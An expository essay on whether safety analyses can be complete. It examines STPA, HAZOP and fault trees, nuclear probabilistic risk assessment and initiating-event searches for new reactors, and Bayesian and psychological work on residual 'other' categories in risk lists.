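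Three yes-or-no questions show that these classes cover every case. Suppose the thrusters have stopped in mid-air. The first question is whether the lander received a command to disable them. If it didn't, the scenario belongs to the fourth class, which includes running out of fuel. If it did, the second question is whether the thruster controller sent that command. If it didn't, the scenario belongs to the third class, where another controller may have sent the command or an old command may have arrived late. If the thruster controller did send it, the third question is whether any of the controller's inputs correctly showed that the lander was in the air. The answer determines whether the scenario belongs to the first class or the second.

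These are splits into A and not-A, so every scenario falls into one of the classes. The same questions apply to a command that should have taken effect but didn't, such as when the engines keep running after landing.

The second class, in which the touchdown signal is wrong, leads most directly to the real accident. The analyst first assumes that the sensors have not failed. According to their specification, working sensors report touchdown only when vibration exceeds some threshold X, so the scenario requires vibration above X while the lander is still in the air. The analyst can get this far without knowing anything about the descent, and can then ask the engineers what could shake the legs that much before landing.

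An analysis based on failures could easily miss that question. Thomas imagines an assessment in which the software requires three touchdown sensors to agree. All three would then have to fail together, with a probability of one in a billion. But if the legs vibrate as they unfold, all three sensors can give the wrong signal without failing.

The first class also points towards the accident, because it suggests a requirement that the software must not stop the engines unless it is receiving a landing signal at that moment. According to Thomas, the real software lacked this requirement, and the omission contributed to the crash. Both routes look convincing partly because he already knew what had happened. They show that the method can lead an analyst to the right question, but a team might still have missed the right answer before launch.

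The lists of causes in Thomas's slides end in "Etc." The list for the vibration question gives two causes, the unfolding of the legs and the forces from the parachute opening. For the controller, the analyst considers six listed things: its responsibilities, its control algorithm, its process model, how it interprets its inputs, its internal state, and any other inputs it receives. The feedback list includes missing, delayed, corrupted and overloaded signals. Thomas warns that one set of causes from real projects is "not a checklist". For a quick analysis, he suggests asking the experts on the system, which took less than 15 minutes in one project.

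The logical part can be extended a little further. In his thesis, Thomas applies the four types of unsafe control action to feedback, so that a signal may be missing, wrong, mistimed, or too short or too long. The same proof applies to an on-off signal. An analyst can therefore go through every arrow in the diagram, upward or downward, and be sure of having considered each way its signal could be wrong. The diagram does not list what could make the signal wrong, such as the things that can shake a landing leg. Those causes are usually a matter of physics, software or human behaviour.

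### "No causes are omitted"

Leveson and Thomas acknowledge several limits. Before the analysis begins, the stakeholders choose which losses it covers. The first list of hazards is provisional, because later steps may uncover new ones. If an analyst finds a command that seems dangerous but leads to none of the listed hazards, they advise looking for a missing hazard. This helps check the list, but only if somebody notices the command.

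A control structure is designed to show who can send which information to whom, not how the parts are wired. The handbook also notes that the diagram does not typically show which parts are physically close together or how a fire might spread.

An example in the handbook shows why that can matter. In 2013, two lithium-ion batteries on airliners malfunctioned. The aircraft had a system that was supposed to open and close valves to carry smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move. The battery and the smoke system could look unrelated in a control diagram. STPA does prompt the analyst to ask why the valves might not respond, and the handbook suggests loss of power as one possible cause. But the analyst would need to look at the wiring to discover that the smoke and the loss of power had the same source.

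Alongside these limits, the handbook makes a much bigger claim, that "no causes are omitted from the STAMP model". STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is the theory of how accidents happen that STPA is based on. The claim is true in a sense, because STAMP explains accidents by inadequate control, and the handbook interprets control so broadly that almost any cause fits. Control includes redundant parts, maintenance, training, regulation, insurance, workplace culture and even self-interest. If a fire spreads from one cable to another, for example, that counts as a failure to control the distance between them.

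That gives STAMP room for every cause, but an analysis based on it won't necessarily find them all. For example, an analyst whose diagram contains no distances may never think of the two cables. The handbook also lists among STPA's advantages that it covers software and human operators, "ensuring that the hazard analysis includes all potential causal factors in losses". The claim to include all causal factors is too strong, and the lists that end in "Etc." are enough to refute it.

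### Does STPA find more than other methods?

A method with open lists of causes may still find more causes than other methods. In her 2004 paper, Leveson compared STPA with a fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had drawn for TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The tree had nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, a near mid-air collision, and Leveson considered it the best she had seen for a complex system that relied on software.

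The tree nevertheless left out the scenario behind the Lake Constance collision, the worst accident involving TCAS. One crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the ground controller, and followed the controller. In STPA, the analyst specifically checks whether two controllers can give conflicting commands. Leveson cautions against making too much of this, because she already knew about the accident when she did her analysis.

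Leveson attributes the difference to STPA's criteria for finding problems, whereas a fault tree depends on the analyst's imagination. Her own account makes this contrast less sharp, because MITRE had also started from the unsafe commands of each controller, and she writes that much of the STPA analysis would fit into a fault tree. Some of the gaps arose because MITRE stopped early, labelling a branch as human factors and developing it no further. An analyst using STPA would have gone on to ask what information the pilot was missing and why.

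According to the 2018 handbook, many evaluations had compared STPA with fault trees, HAZOP and other methods, and in all of them STPA found every scenario the other methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Its source for this is presentations at MIT's own workshops on STPA. Leveson is more careful in her 2026 article, where she writes that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. She thinks they often put STPA at a disadvantage, because experienced HAZOP teams compete with people new to STPA and the systems are often very simple.

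The comparison that she considers the most scientific examined a system at a fertiliser plant that removed carbon dioxide from a gas stream and had both automatic and human controls. Jamal, Thomas and colleagues published it in 2022. Before the plant opened, a HAZOP team with many experts on the system had analysed it, led by facilitators with decades of experience. Independent reviewers then checked the results for omissions. The team produced 436 actions, most of them about alarms, interlocks, procedures and conditions such as "no flow".

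The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because there was no requirement for a valve that supplied seal gas to close whenever the methanator, a reactor in the plant, shut down automatically. None of the 436 actions covered this. A second team applied STPA without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the system less well. According to Leveson, only the STPA team identified the causes of the fire and the corrections that were made afterwards.

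Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. The HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing or unsafe logic in the automatic controllers, missing feedback, or conflicts between controllers. One example was a condition that could trigger an automatic shutdown downstream while also prompting an operator to open a valve. This result fits the method, because the third and fourth steps of STPA cover these kinds of problem.

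However, the choice of case favoured STPA. The researchers picked a system that had an incident because its HAZOP team had missed the cause, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on that incident. A plant where HAZOP had caught a problem and prevented a fire would have had no such incident to study. The smaller team and shorter time make the STPA result more impressive, but they don't remove this bias.

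One case like this can show that an analysis with hundreds of findings and an independent review can still miss something important. It also shows that STPA can lead a team to a missing requirement in a system it doesn't know well. It cannot show how often this happens, or whether the STPA team missed causes of accidents that the plant hasn't had yet. Thomas's slides list successes that include finding catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification, but this list has the same limits because it includes only what STPA caught.

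Leveson herself calls for more comparisons, including tests of trained analysts' performance and of what the methods cost. A fairer test would apply both methods to many plants before they open, so that the plants aren't chosen because of their accidents, and then count the later incidents that each method's team failed to anticipate.

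## How do nuclear risk analysts search for the events that start accidents?

Nuclear engineers also work with open-ended lists of causes, but regulators expect them to estimate how often accidents will happen as well. They do this with probabilistic risk assessment, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires for several kinds of reactor licence. *Letter Report for the Internal Event Hazard Assessment for NGNP* (Henry, Beck and Galyean, 2008), a study of three proposed gas-cooled reactors, describes the method as a way to work out what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

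Analysts begin answering the first question by listing initiating events. An initiating event is a disturbance, such as a leaking pipe, a power cut, an earthquake or an operator's mistake, that starts a possible accident sequence. It may do no harm by itself, but something else in the plant then has to work to prevent harm.

### What can follow from one leak

Analysts use an event tree to trace what could happen after an initiating event, working forward in time, unlike in a fault tree. *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (Moe, 2020) gives an example for a reactor cooled by helium gas. The initiating event is a hole up to 10 millimetres across in the vessels and pipes that hold the helium. The assumed frequency is 0.1 such leaks a year, or one every ten years.

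The analysts then ask a series of yes-or-no questions. Can valves isolate the leak? If not, does the main cooling loop keep working? If that fails too, does the backup loop work? Later questions concern pumping out the remaining helium, passive cooling and the filters in the building's ventilation. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the frequency of that sequence. The table shows four sequences and omits factors very close to 1.

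| What happens after the leak | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Valves isolate the leak and the plant keeps running | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.99 | 0.0495 |
| The leak continues, but the main loop cools the reactor | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.045 |
| The main loop fails, but the backup loop cools the reactor | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0045 |
| Both loops fail, but the pumping, passive cooling and filters work | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.99 | 0.00045 |

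If either loop keeps running, the only radioactive material that can escape is what was already circulating in the helium. If both fail, the fuel heats up and, more than a day later, releases a little more. The full tree has 20 sequences. Moe describes the numbers as engineering judgements, good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates.

Every question has only two answers, so the 20 sequences cover everything that can follow from the leak, at the level of detail of those questions. The weak point is the list of initiating events. The total risk is:

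R = Σᵢ fᵢ × (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the frequency of initiating event i, pᵢⱼ is the probability that it leads to sequence j, and cᵢⱼ is the harm that sequence causes. If an analyst overlooks helium leaks, the outer sum loses a term, along with all 20 of its sequences. The omission can't be detected from the remaining trees, because the probabilities in each still add up to 1.

Analysts reduce the danger from unlisted events by grouping initiating events according to how the plant must respond. A cracked weld and a corroded pipe can both cause a small leak, so they share an event tree. If a third cause is missing from the list, the assumed frequency of leaks may be too low, but the tree still describes what happens after a leak.

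Grouping doesn't help if the unlisted cause also damages the equipment meant to respond. An earthquake might crack a pipe and also cut the power to both cooling loops, in which case the loops' failure probabilities of 0.1 are far too low. Henry and colleagues give this as the reason for treating fires, floods and earthquakes separately.

### From a release down to its causes

Analysts often draw a master logic diagram to find initiating events. It looks like a fault tree, but they use it to list events, not to calculate probabilities. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) describes the strategy as "completeness of events by level". The analyst tries to make each level cover everything in the level above before going further down.

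The top-level loss is a release of radioactive material, so the analysts in Moe's example first list the sources of that material. Sources inside the helium boundary include the fuel, traces of uranium outside the fuel particles, radioactive dust and the helium itself. Those outside include stored fuel, the system that purifies the helium, and the waste systems. Every source is either inside or outside the boundary, and designers can complete each list by following the material through the plant.

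The next level contains the barriers between each source and the outside. For fuel in the core, these are the coatings on each fuel particle, the surrounding graphite, the helium boundary and the reactor building. Material from the core has to get through or around all of them to escape, so this level is complete if the drawings are accurate.

The next level down consists of the safety functions that protect the barriers. Moe's list includes controlling the heat the reactor generates, removing heat, preventing chemical attack and maintaining the shape of the core and vessel. These functions address the particular dangers that engineers know about, so the completeness of this level depends on their knowledge of physics and materials, not on logic alone. A purely logical split would divide the causes of barrier failure into too much load and too little strength, as with the gas tank.

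Henry and colleagues divide a similar reactor differently, using five branches: chemical attack, heat removal, the primary boundary, additions of reactivity (changes that speed up the chain reaction) and long-term phenomena. They accept that some of these overlap. Both divisions may be adequate, but neither follows from the definition of a release.

Physics can still supply an exhaustive split further down. Under heat removal, Henry and colleagues list a normal, a backup and an emergency cooling system. Each can fail because its coolant stops flowing or because nothing cools the coolant. For a system that circulates gas through the core, the heat it carries away each second is:

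Q = m × c × (T_out − T_in)

Here m is the mass of gas flowing per second, c is its heat capacity, and the temperatures are those of the gas leaving and entering the core. If Q is too low, at least one factor must be too low. A low m is a loss of flow. The temperature difference will be too small if the gas returns to the core without being cooled. The heat capacity can also change, for instance if air mixes with the helium. The diagram lists air entering the reactor under the heading of chemical attack, but under heat removal, only a general entry for "any unanticipated problems" would cover the air's effect on cooling.

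A loss of flow divides into a blockage, a leak and a failure to circulate the gas. No equation gives the possible causes of a blockage, so from here on the list depends on what people have seen in other plants or can imagine in this one. This shows in entries such as "any unanticipated reactivity feedback phenomena" and "Chemical attack - other", for which nobody can draw an event tree.

Henry and colleagues then used their judgement to remove some entries. They dropped the long-term effects because these develop slowly enough for operators to notice. They also dropped unknown effects of heat and radiation, which they expected designers to discover during testing.

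The history of Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled reactor in Colorado, is a reason for caution. It received its full-power licence in 1973, but testing and design problems delayed commercial operation until 1979, and it produced less than 15% of the electricity it could have. Water leaked into the helium from the bearings of the machines that circulated the gas. Temperatures in the core oscillated, and control rods sometimes failed to shut the reactor down.

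Henry and colleagues searched this record for initiating events that a new reactor might share. One problem in the record was that the plant's original design analyses had been inadequate. Earlier reviewers could not determine exactly what was wrong with them, so Henry and colleagues concluded that "no additional initiating events are indicated". But not knowing what was wrong with the analyses is no evidence that their flaws could not start an accident.

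Moe also describes using operating experience and earlier studies to "ensure completeness of the exhaustive list", a check that would be unnecessary if logic alone had made the list exhaustive.

### Why start from a blank sheet of paper?

The earliest reviewers of reactor safety had little experience to draw on. Edward Teller, who chaired the first US reactor safeguards committee from 1947 to 1949, said it asked the planner of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and then tried to imagine a worse one. If the committee succeeded, it judged the planner's analysis inadequate. In 1959 Clifford Beck, a member of the regulatory staff, admitted that nobody could be sure of having examined every potential accident, but he thought the search often made a plant substantially safer.

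Regulators later began using lists. In 1966 they published examples of accidents that applicants should analyse, and in 1975 they published a full review plan for reactors cooled by ordinary water. They reissued the plan in 1981 with many new positions, most of which came from the Three Mile Island accident.

In Regulatory Guide 1.254, published in March 2026, the NRC advises applicants to put such lists aside and start from "a blank sheet of paper". It gives three reasons. Applicants may carry over assumptions about an older plant without noticing, and the list may be out of date. People with a list in front of them also tend to ask which of its events apply to their plant instead of which events are missing.

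The NRC's independent advisory committee had pressed for this approach since 2019. It warned that people tend to believe that new designs are perfect, especially those that eliminate the main failures of existing reactors.

The applicant first assembles a team of at least three people whose expertise covers subjects such as reactor physics, plant operations and risk analysis. The team looks for radioactive material throughout the plant, including in spent fuel stores and waste systems, and in every operating state, including refuelling. It also looks for chemicals that could affect an accident. The team then identifies the barriers and safety functions and chooses its search methods.

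The NRC recommends considering a combination of methods, especially for new designs. It says pairing a bottom-up method, such as HAZOP or FMEA, with a top-down one, such as a master logic diagram, has proved effective. A well-engineered plant can usually tolerate the failure of any single component, so an FMEA of components may find few initiating events. The NRC therefore describes a version of FMEA in which analysts assume that a whole system, or one of its redundant trains, has failed. It adds a separate search for human errors, and tells applicants with several reactors on one site to consider events that affect more than one.

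Combining methods helps most when they have different weaknesses, but these methods share one. According to the guide's appendix, FMEA and fault trees can miss dangerous interactions between parts that have not failed, master logic diagrams have similar limitations, and HAZOP examines the parts of a system individually. Analysts using STPA look directly for dangerous interactions between working parts, including the kind that led to the Moerdijk explosion. The NRC doesn't list STPA, but applicants may use unlisted methods if they justify them.

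After the search, the team returns to old lists and past experience. It checks that its results include every initiating event that has occurred at relevant plants, and looks for ideas in earlier analyses of other designs. An independent reviewer then examines the search and the list. A peer review of the risk assessment can serve as this review, and the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022) explains how the agency judges such assessments. Finally, the applicant compares the events chosen for the licence application with those for similar plants and justifies any differences.

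Using the list last makes sense because it can then expose omissions without having narrowed the search. But an independent reviewer may share the team's false beliefs, as a reviewer at Moerdijk probably would have.

The NRC calls for an "exhaustive" search in its main text. In the appendix, it sets the goal of a "reasonably complete" set that captures all foreseeable initiating events, which more accurately describes what these methods can achieve. It also tells applicants to keep revising the list as the design develops and throughout the plant's life.

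### What if something is still missing?

Nuclear risk assessment has had this problem from the start. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first such assessment of water-cooled reactors. According to Moe, these reactors had operated for only about 400 reactor-years by then, and nobody had calculated failure rates from that record. The analysts used data on gas pipelines and fossil-fuel power stations to estimate how often coolant pipes would break.

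A record of 400 reactor-years is a useful check for common events but a poor one for rare events. An event that happens on average once in 100 reactor-years has a 98% chance of appearing in such a record. For an event that happens on average once in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance is 4%.

The NRC asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group concluded that event trees and fault trees cannot, even in principle, be mathematically complete. It thought analysts should instead try to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk.

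Their conclusion is correct about real plants, but too strong if it also applies to models. Their advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because an analyst usually can't show that an omitted contribution is small without knowing what it is.

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines completeness uncertainty as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model does not account for. It distinguishes omissions that the analysts know about from those they don't.

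A plant's owner may know, for example, that the assessment leaves out earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. The owner can extend the assessment or show that the omission doesn't matter. One way to show this is to screen out the omitted event, as when a plant is too far from the sea for a tsunami to reach it. Another is to calculate an upper bound on the risk the event adds. If an omitted event happens at most once in 100 million years, and the analyst pessimistically assumes that it always kills the person whose risk is being calculated, it adds at most 0.00000001 to that person's annual risk of death. One limit that Moe describes, for the average early-death risk to people living within a mile of the site, is 0.0000005 a year, so the omitted event can account for at most 2% of that limit.

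Some omissions are known but hard to bound. Drouin and colleagues mention the effects of ageing and of how an organisation works, which risk assessments typically leave out because analysts don't agree on how to model them. For example, bad management makes a plant more dangerous, but it is hard to calculate by how much.

Analysts cannot screen or bound an omission they have not recognised. For such omissions, Drouin and colleagues recommend measures outside the risk model, such as safety margins, along with monitoring, feedback and corrective action. The NRC also expects risk assessment to support its traditional policy of defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. These measures can all work against causes that are not on any list.

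A safety margin is the gap between what a part has to withstand and what it can withstand. If a vessel can hold twice its normal pressure, it will survive a moderate rise in pressure, whatever causes the rise. But the margin helps only against the kind of load it was designed for, so the vessel may still fail if its metal becomes brittle.

Defence in depth works similarly. If an unlisted event breaks the helium boundary, the coatings on the fuel particles can still hold most of the radioactive material. The helium-cooled reactor in Moe's example also produces less power as it gets hotter, even if the control rods fail to drop. This feature responds to the overheating itself, so it doesn't depend on a complete list of causes. The layers have to be independent, though, or a single event such as an earthquake can defeat several of them at once.

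Monitoring can reveal a hazard missing from the list before it causes serious harm. Operators may notice a small leak or a worn part and add its cause to the list. Moe notes that even passive equipment, which has no moving parts to fail, can degrade over time, so it may need regular inspection. But monitoring does little against an event whose first sign is a large release.

### What do new reactor designs lack?

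The established practice has three main supports: one dominant loss, well-understood physics and decades of operation. New designs keep some of each.

The main loss is still a release of radioactive material. For water-cooled reactors, analysts also use an intermediate point, core damage, and can compare plants by how often it is likely to happen. Moe reports that this measure is not useful for many of the new designs, because they use different fuels and coolants and some cannot have the same kind of core damage. For those designs, analysts have to follow each accident sequence through to a release.

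Analysts also have to consider radioactive material outside the core. Some molten-salt reactors process their fuel while running, which puts radioactive material in equipment that a conventional plant doesn't have. Moe's two main examples, a helium-cooled reactor and a sodium-cooled one called PRISM, leave out sources outside the core because the designers had not yet worked out enough detail. This known omission is large if the aim is to cover every release.

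Engineers have less experience of how new reactor designs behave. *Toward a Generic PRA Framework for Sodium Fast Reactors* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares PRISM with three other reactors that sit in a pool of liquid sodium. Many assessments of water-cooled reactors centre on a break in a large coolant pipe outside the reactor vessel. That event doesn't apply directly to these designs, because the sodium that cools the core stays inside the vessel. But sodium reacts with air and water, so analysts have to consider fires and chemical reactions that a list for water-cooled reactors would not contain.

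A list from older sodium-cooled reactors would have gaps too. In those reactors, sodium heats water to make steam. The new Natrium reactor instead sends its heat to tanks of molten salt, so a leaking heat exchanger could bring sodium into contact with salt. Liu and colleagues treat the connection between the reactor and the salt tanks as a separate module because it adds initiating events and changes the frequencies of old ones.

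Many of these designs also depend on passive cooling, such as air rising past the reactor vessel without a fan. This removes some familiar initiating events and failures, such as pump failures, but Liu and colleagues mention that the cooling still needs a high enough sodium level, a clear path for the air and, in some designs, dampers in the right position. An unlisted event that blocks the air could disable the system that engineers rely on to handle unlisted events.

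Analysts have more experience with some types of reactor than with others. Moe reports a rich history of risk assessment for sodium-cooled and helium-cooled reactors, and points out that new plants share many pumps, valves and electrical parts with existing ones. Analysts can use existing failure rates for these parts. They have much less data on new components and on rare breaks in pipes and vessels. Even thousands of reactor-years are too few to estimate the rarest failures from statistics alone, so analysts of water-cooled reactors also ask experts for estimates.

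Liu and colleagues have compiled 11 families of initiating events for pool-type sodium reactors, based mainly on studies of PRISM and of EBR-II, an experimental reactor that had already operated. The NRC warns against starting a search from a ready-made list like this one. The list would be valuable at the end of a search, when a team that started from a blank sheet could use it to check for events it had missed. But it cannot help a team find an event that is also missing from the older studies. Liu and colleagues also found little public detail on event trees or fault trees to check the list against for two of the four reactors, ARC-100 and Natrium.

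To gain some of the missing experience, the NRC's advisory committee recommended in 2021 that new designs have a route to a licence that includes extra testing and monitoring, much as engineers would test a prototype.

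## What is lost when a list is completed with a category for everything else?

Henry and colleagues ended one branch of their reactor diagram with "Chemical attack - other". This is a residual category, an entry that covers whatever the list does not name. Anyone can complete any list this way without knowing anything about the system. The list then meets the definition of relative completeness, because every path to a loss that avoids the named hazards falls under the residual category.

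Two risk consultants with long experience of nuclear plants defended completing a list with a category for everything else, although it looks like cheating. Later analysts have tried to calculate how large that category should be.

### A row for whatever nobody thought of

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treat a risk analysis as a table in which each row gives a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. They imagine a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who argues that every analysis is incomplete, because the real list of scenarios is infinite and any table is finite. The critic worries only about scenarios nobody thought of, and so will never be satisfied.

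Kaplan and Garrick accept this point about the table but don't think it is a reason not to build reactors. They argue that every alternative, including doing nothing, has its own risks, and that an analysis of those would be incomplete too. That is true, but the gaps need not be equally large, since an analyst has more reason to expect surprises from the first reactor of its kind than from the hundredth.

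Their other reply is to add a row. If the table has N scenarios, row N + 1 stands for all the others, and the set becomes "logically complete". They admit that this looks like a trick, but they think it is slightly more than that, because it replaces the complaint that the list is incomplete with the question of how probable row N + 1 is. They also point out that there is always some evidence about that probability, because no scenario of that kind has happened yet. If one had, analysts would have given it its own row.

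Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a quiet record is worth. Suppose an analyst thinks that unlisted accidents happen either once in 100 reactor-years or once in 10,000, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. The chance of 400 reactor-years without such an accident is 0.018 at the higher rate and 0.961 at the lower one. After 400 quiet reactor-years, the probability of the higher rate is therefore:

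0.018 / (0.018 + 0.961) ≈ 0.02

The record lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 2%. If the two possible rates are instead once in 10,000 reactor-years and once in a million, the same record lowers it only to 49%.

Kaplan and Garrick set the number of unlisted accidents to zero at every plant, because analysts add each accident to the list once it has happened. Another problem, which they don't discuss, is that the count would be zero even in an industry that had a surprise every year. To get evidence of what the list misses, analysts have to freeze it on some date and count the later accidents that were not on it. If there were five in 400 reactor-years, the list was missing accidents that happen about once in 80 reactor-years, even though all five are on today's list.

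Twenty years later, Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, returned to the definition because different search methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. Their refined definition requires the set to be complete, finite and disjoint, so that every course of events falls under exactly one of a limited number of entries. A list can meet these conditions with or without an "other" entry.

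The chapter *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2012) starts from the success scenario, which describes everything that has to happen for the system to work. Each required step defines a set of failures in which that step does not happen, and together these sets cover every way the system can fail.

For a Mars lander, the steps to success might be reaching the planet, surviving entry into the atmosphere and touching down slowly. Every lost lander misses at least one of these steps. If a lander misses several, the analyst can keep the entries disjoint by filing the loss under the first one missed. "Does not touch down slowly" specifies the causes no better than "other" does, but engineers can measure the landing speed. The list is complete only relative to the description of success. If the description for a mission to an icy moon omits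 keeping Earth's microbes off the moon, a mission that contaminates it can still count as a success.

### Putting a number on unknown causes

In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) add the residual category to the fault tree. They place an OR gate under the failure of each system or subsystem, with the known causes and an undeveloped event called "unknown failure causes" as its inputs.

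Let P_K be the probability that known causes make the system fail, P_U the probability that unknown causes do, and P_T the total probability of failure. Adding P_K and P_U counts the cases where both occur twice, so we subtract them once. If known and unknown causes are independent, those cases have probability P_K × P_U. Then:

P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

P_T − P_K = P_U × (1 − P_K)

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

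If the known risk is 0.1 and the total risk is 0.3, unknown causes have a probability of about 0.22. Known causes ruin 10 out of 100 missions, so for 30 to fail in total, unknown causes must ruin 20 of the other 90.

The independence assumption is doubtful. Everett and Dezfuli defend it by arguing that engineers have investigated the known causes thoroughly, so the remaining ones are probably unrelated to them. But they also write that the missing scenarios typically involve organisational problems or complex interactions, and a badly run organisation may let several things go wrong at once. The assumption matters much less here than for the cut sets of the gas tank, because the overlap between known and unknown causes can't be less than zero or more than P_K, so P_U is between 0.2 and 0.3 in this example.

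The value of P_T matters far more. If the total risk is 0.15, P_U falls to about 0.06, and if it is 0.5, P_U rises to about 0.44. The fault tree can't supply this number, because it contains only known causes. Everett and Dezfuli therefore start from a prior belief, which is what experts believe before they see the analysis, and base it on similar systems. For example, the failure rates of launch vehicles have historically fallen no lower than about 1 in 200 launches, so they think a new design is unlikely to do better than about 1 in 500. If the fault tree for a new rocket gave a risk of 1 in 5,000 and the true risk were 1 in 500, about 90% of the risk would come from causes nobody had listed.

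The Space Shuttle shows that such a gap can occur in practice. Its early risk assessment identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. Hot gas leaking past a booster seal damaged Challenger's external fuel tank, and foam from Columbia's tank punctured the orbiter's wing. Everett and Dezfuli note that such interactions may have little to do with the connections engineers design.

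The experts' prior belief about P_T may also conflict with the results of the fault tree. To reconcile them, Everett and Dezfuli introduce an analysis completeness factor, the share of the total risk that the analysis has found:

C_A = P_K / P_T

In the example above, the completeness factor is one third. It measures the share of the risk covered, not the share of the causes. The first fault tree for the gas tank had two minimal cut sets but lacked a third, corrosion. If nothing else was missing, its completeness factor was 0.000015 / 0.000115, or 13%.

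Nobody knows the true factor in advance, so Everett and Dezfuli give it a probability distribution, with a mean of 0.3 in their example, and use Bayes' theorem to revise the estimate of the total risk, P_T. If an analysis has found a risk of 0.1, and analyses of this kind usually find about 30% of the risk, that is evidence for a total of around 0.33. Ordinary risk assessment is the special case in which the factor is set to exactly 1, which they call the most optimistic assumption possible.

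They don't think the need for a prior belief is a serious limitation, because someone without one would have no grounds for suspecting unknown causes, but such grounds can exist without a prior. At Moerdijk, an engineer who discovered that nobody had repeated the old tests on the new catalyst would have had good grounds for suspicion, without any idea how often such reactors explode. The method suits rockets because they resemble earlier rockets. For a system that doesn't closely resemble earlier ones, P_T is a guess, so the formula's result is also a guess.

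Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle to make a similar objection to Kaplan and Garrick. He argues that nobody can know what probability to give the residual category. He adds that if this probability is too small, an analyst who discovers a new scenario must take probability away from the old ones, because the total has to be 1. Policymakers may then neglect an old scenario that would be very harmful.

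Shackle instead rates how surprising each outcome would be, for example from 0 (perfectly possible) to 10 (astonishing). The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding a scenario leaves the old ratings unchanged.

The point about sums applies to shares of a fixed total, but not to accident frequencies. If engineers discover that corrosion bursts a tank once in 10,000 years, the total frequency of ruptures rises, but the frequency from stuck valves stays the same. Derbyshire's first point is harder to answer, but a regulator can't compare a surprise rating with a limit on deaths per year. It also wouldn't be very surprising if a large plant had some unlisted cause of accidents, so a rating for "something else goes wrong" would be little help in judging whether one plant is safer than another.

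### How much do people put under "other"?

People have to estimate the residual when they can't calculate it. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people do this. They describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

They showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Students had to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimate how many belonged under each branch. Two other groups saw pruned trees, each with three of the named branches missing. The researchers warned all the groups in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

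The table gives the average answers as percentages. The last row shows what "all other problems" would have been if the pruned-tree groups had moved the missing branches' whole share there.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree 1 (29 students) | Pruned tree 2 (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | Missing |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Missing | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | Missing |
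| Ignition system | 14.4 | Missing | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | Missing |
| Mischief | 5.1 | Missing | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct figure for "all other problems" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students with the full tree assigned 39% of the delays to the branches missing from the first pruned tree. Those who saw that pruned tree should have added all 39 percentage points to "all other problems", but they added only about 6 and assigned the rest to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Those who saw the second pruned tree added about 15 of the missing 53 points to "all other problems". A second study gave the same result, and people in it who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

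Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned one. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen from 6% to 44%, but it rose only to 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students with the same tree moved 16%, although both groups who saw this tree were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and lay people, likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

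Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the tendency to judge an event likely if examples of it come easily to mind. A missing branch doesn't prompt anyone to think of examples. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. One is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. If a car's starter turns slowly and the tree has no branch for the starting system, a reader might reasonably file the problem under the battery. The other is credibility, since readers may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important branches and so sensibly infer a low figure for "all other problems".

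Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree, and separately examined which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity can make it worse. Even if credibility had explained the whole effect, the effect could still occur in safety work, because the analysts who estimate the residual may be the same people who drew the tree.

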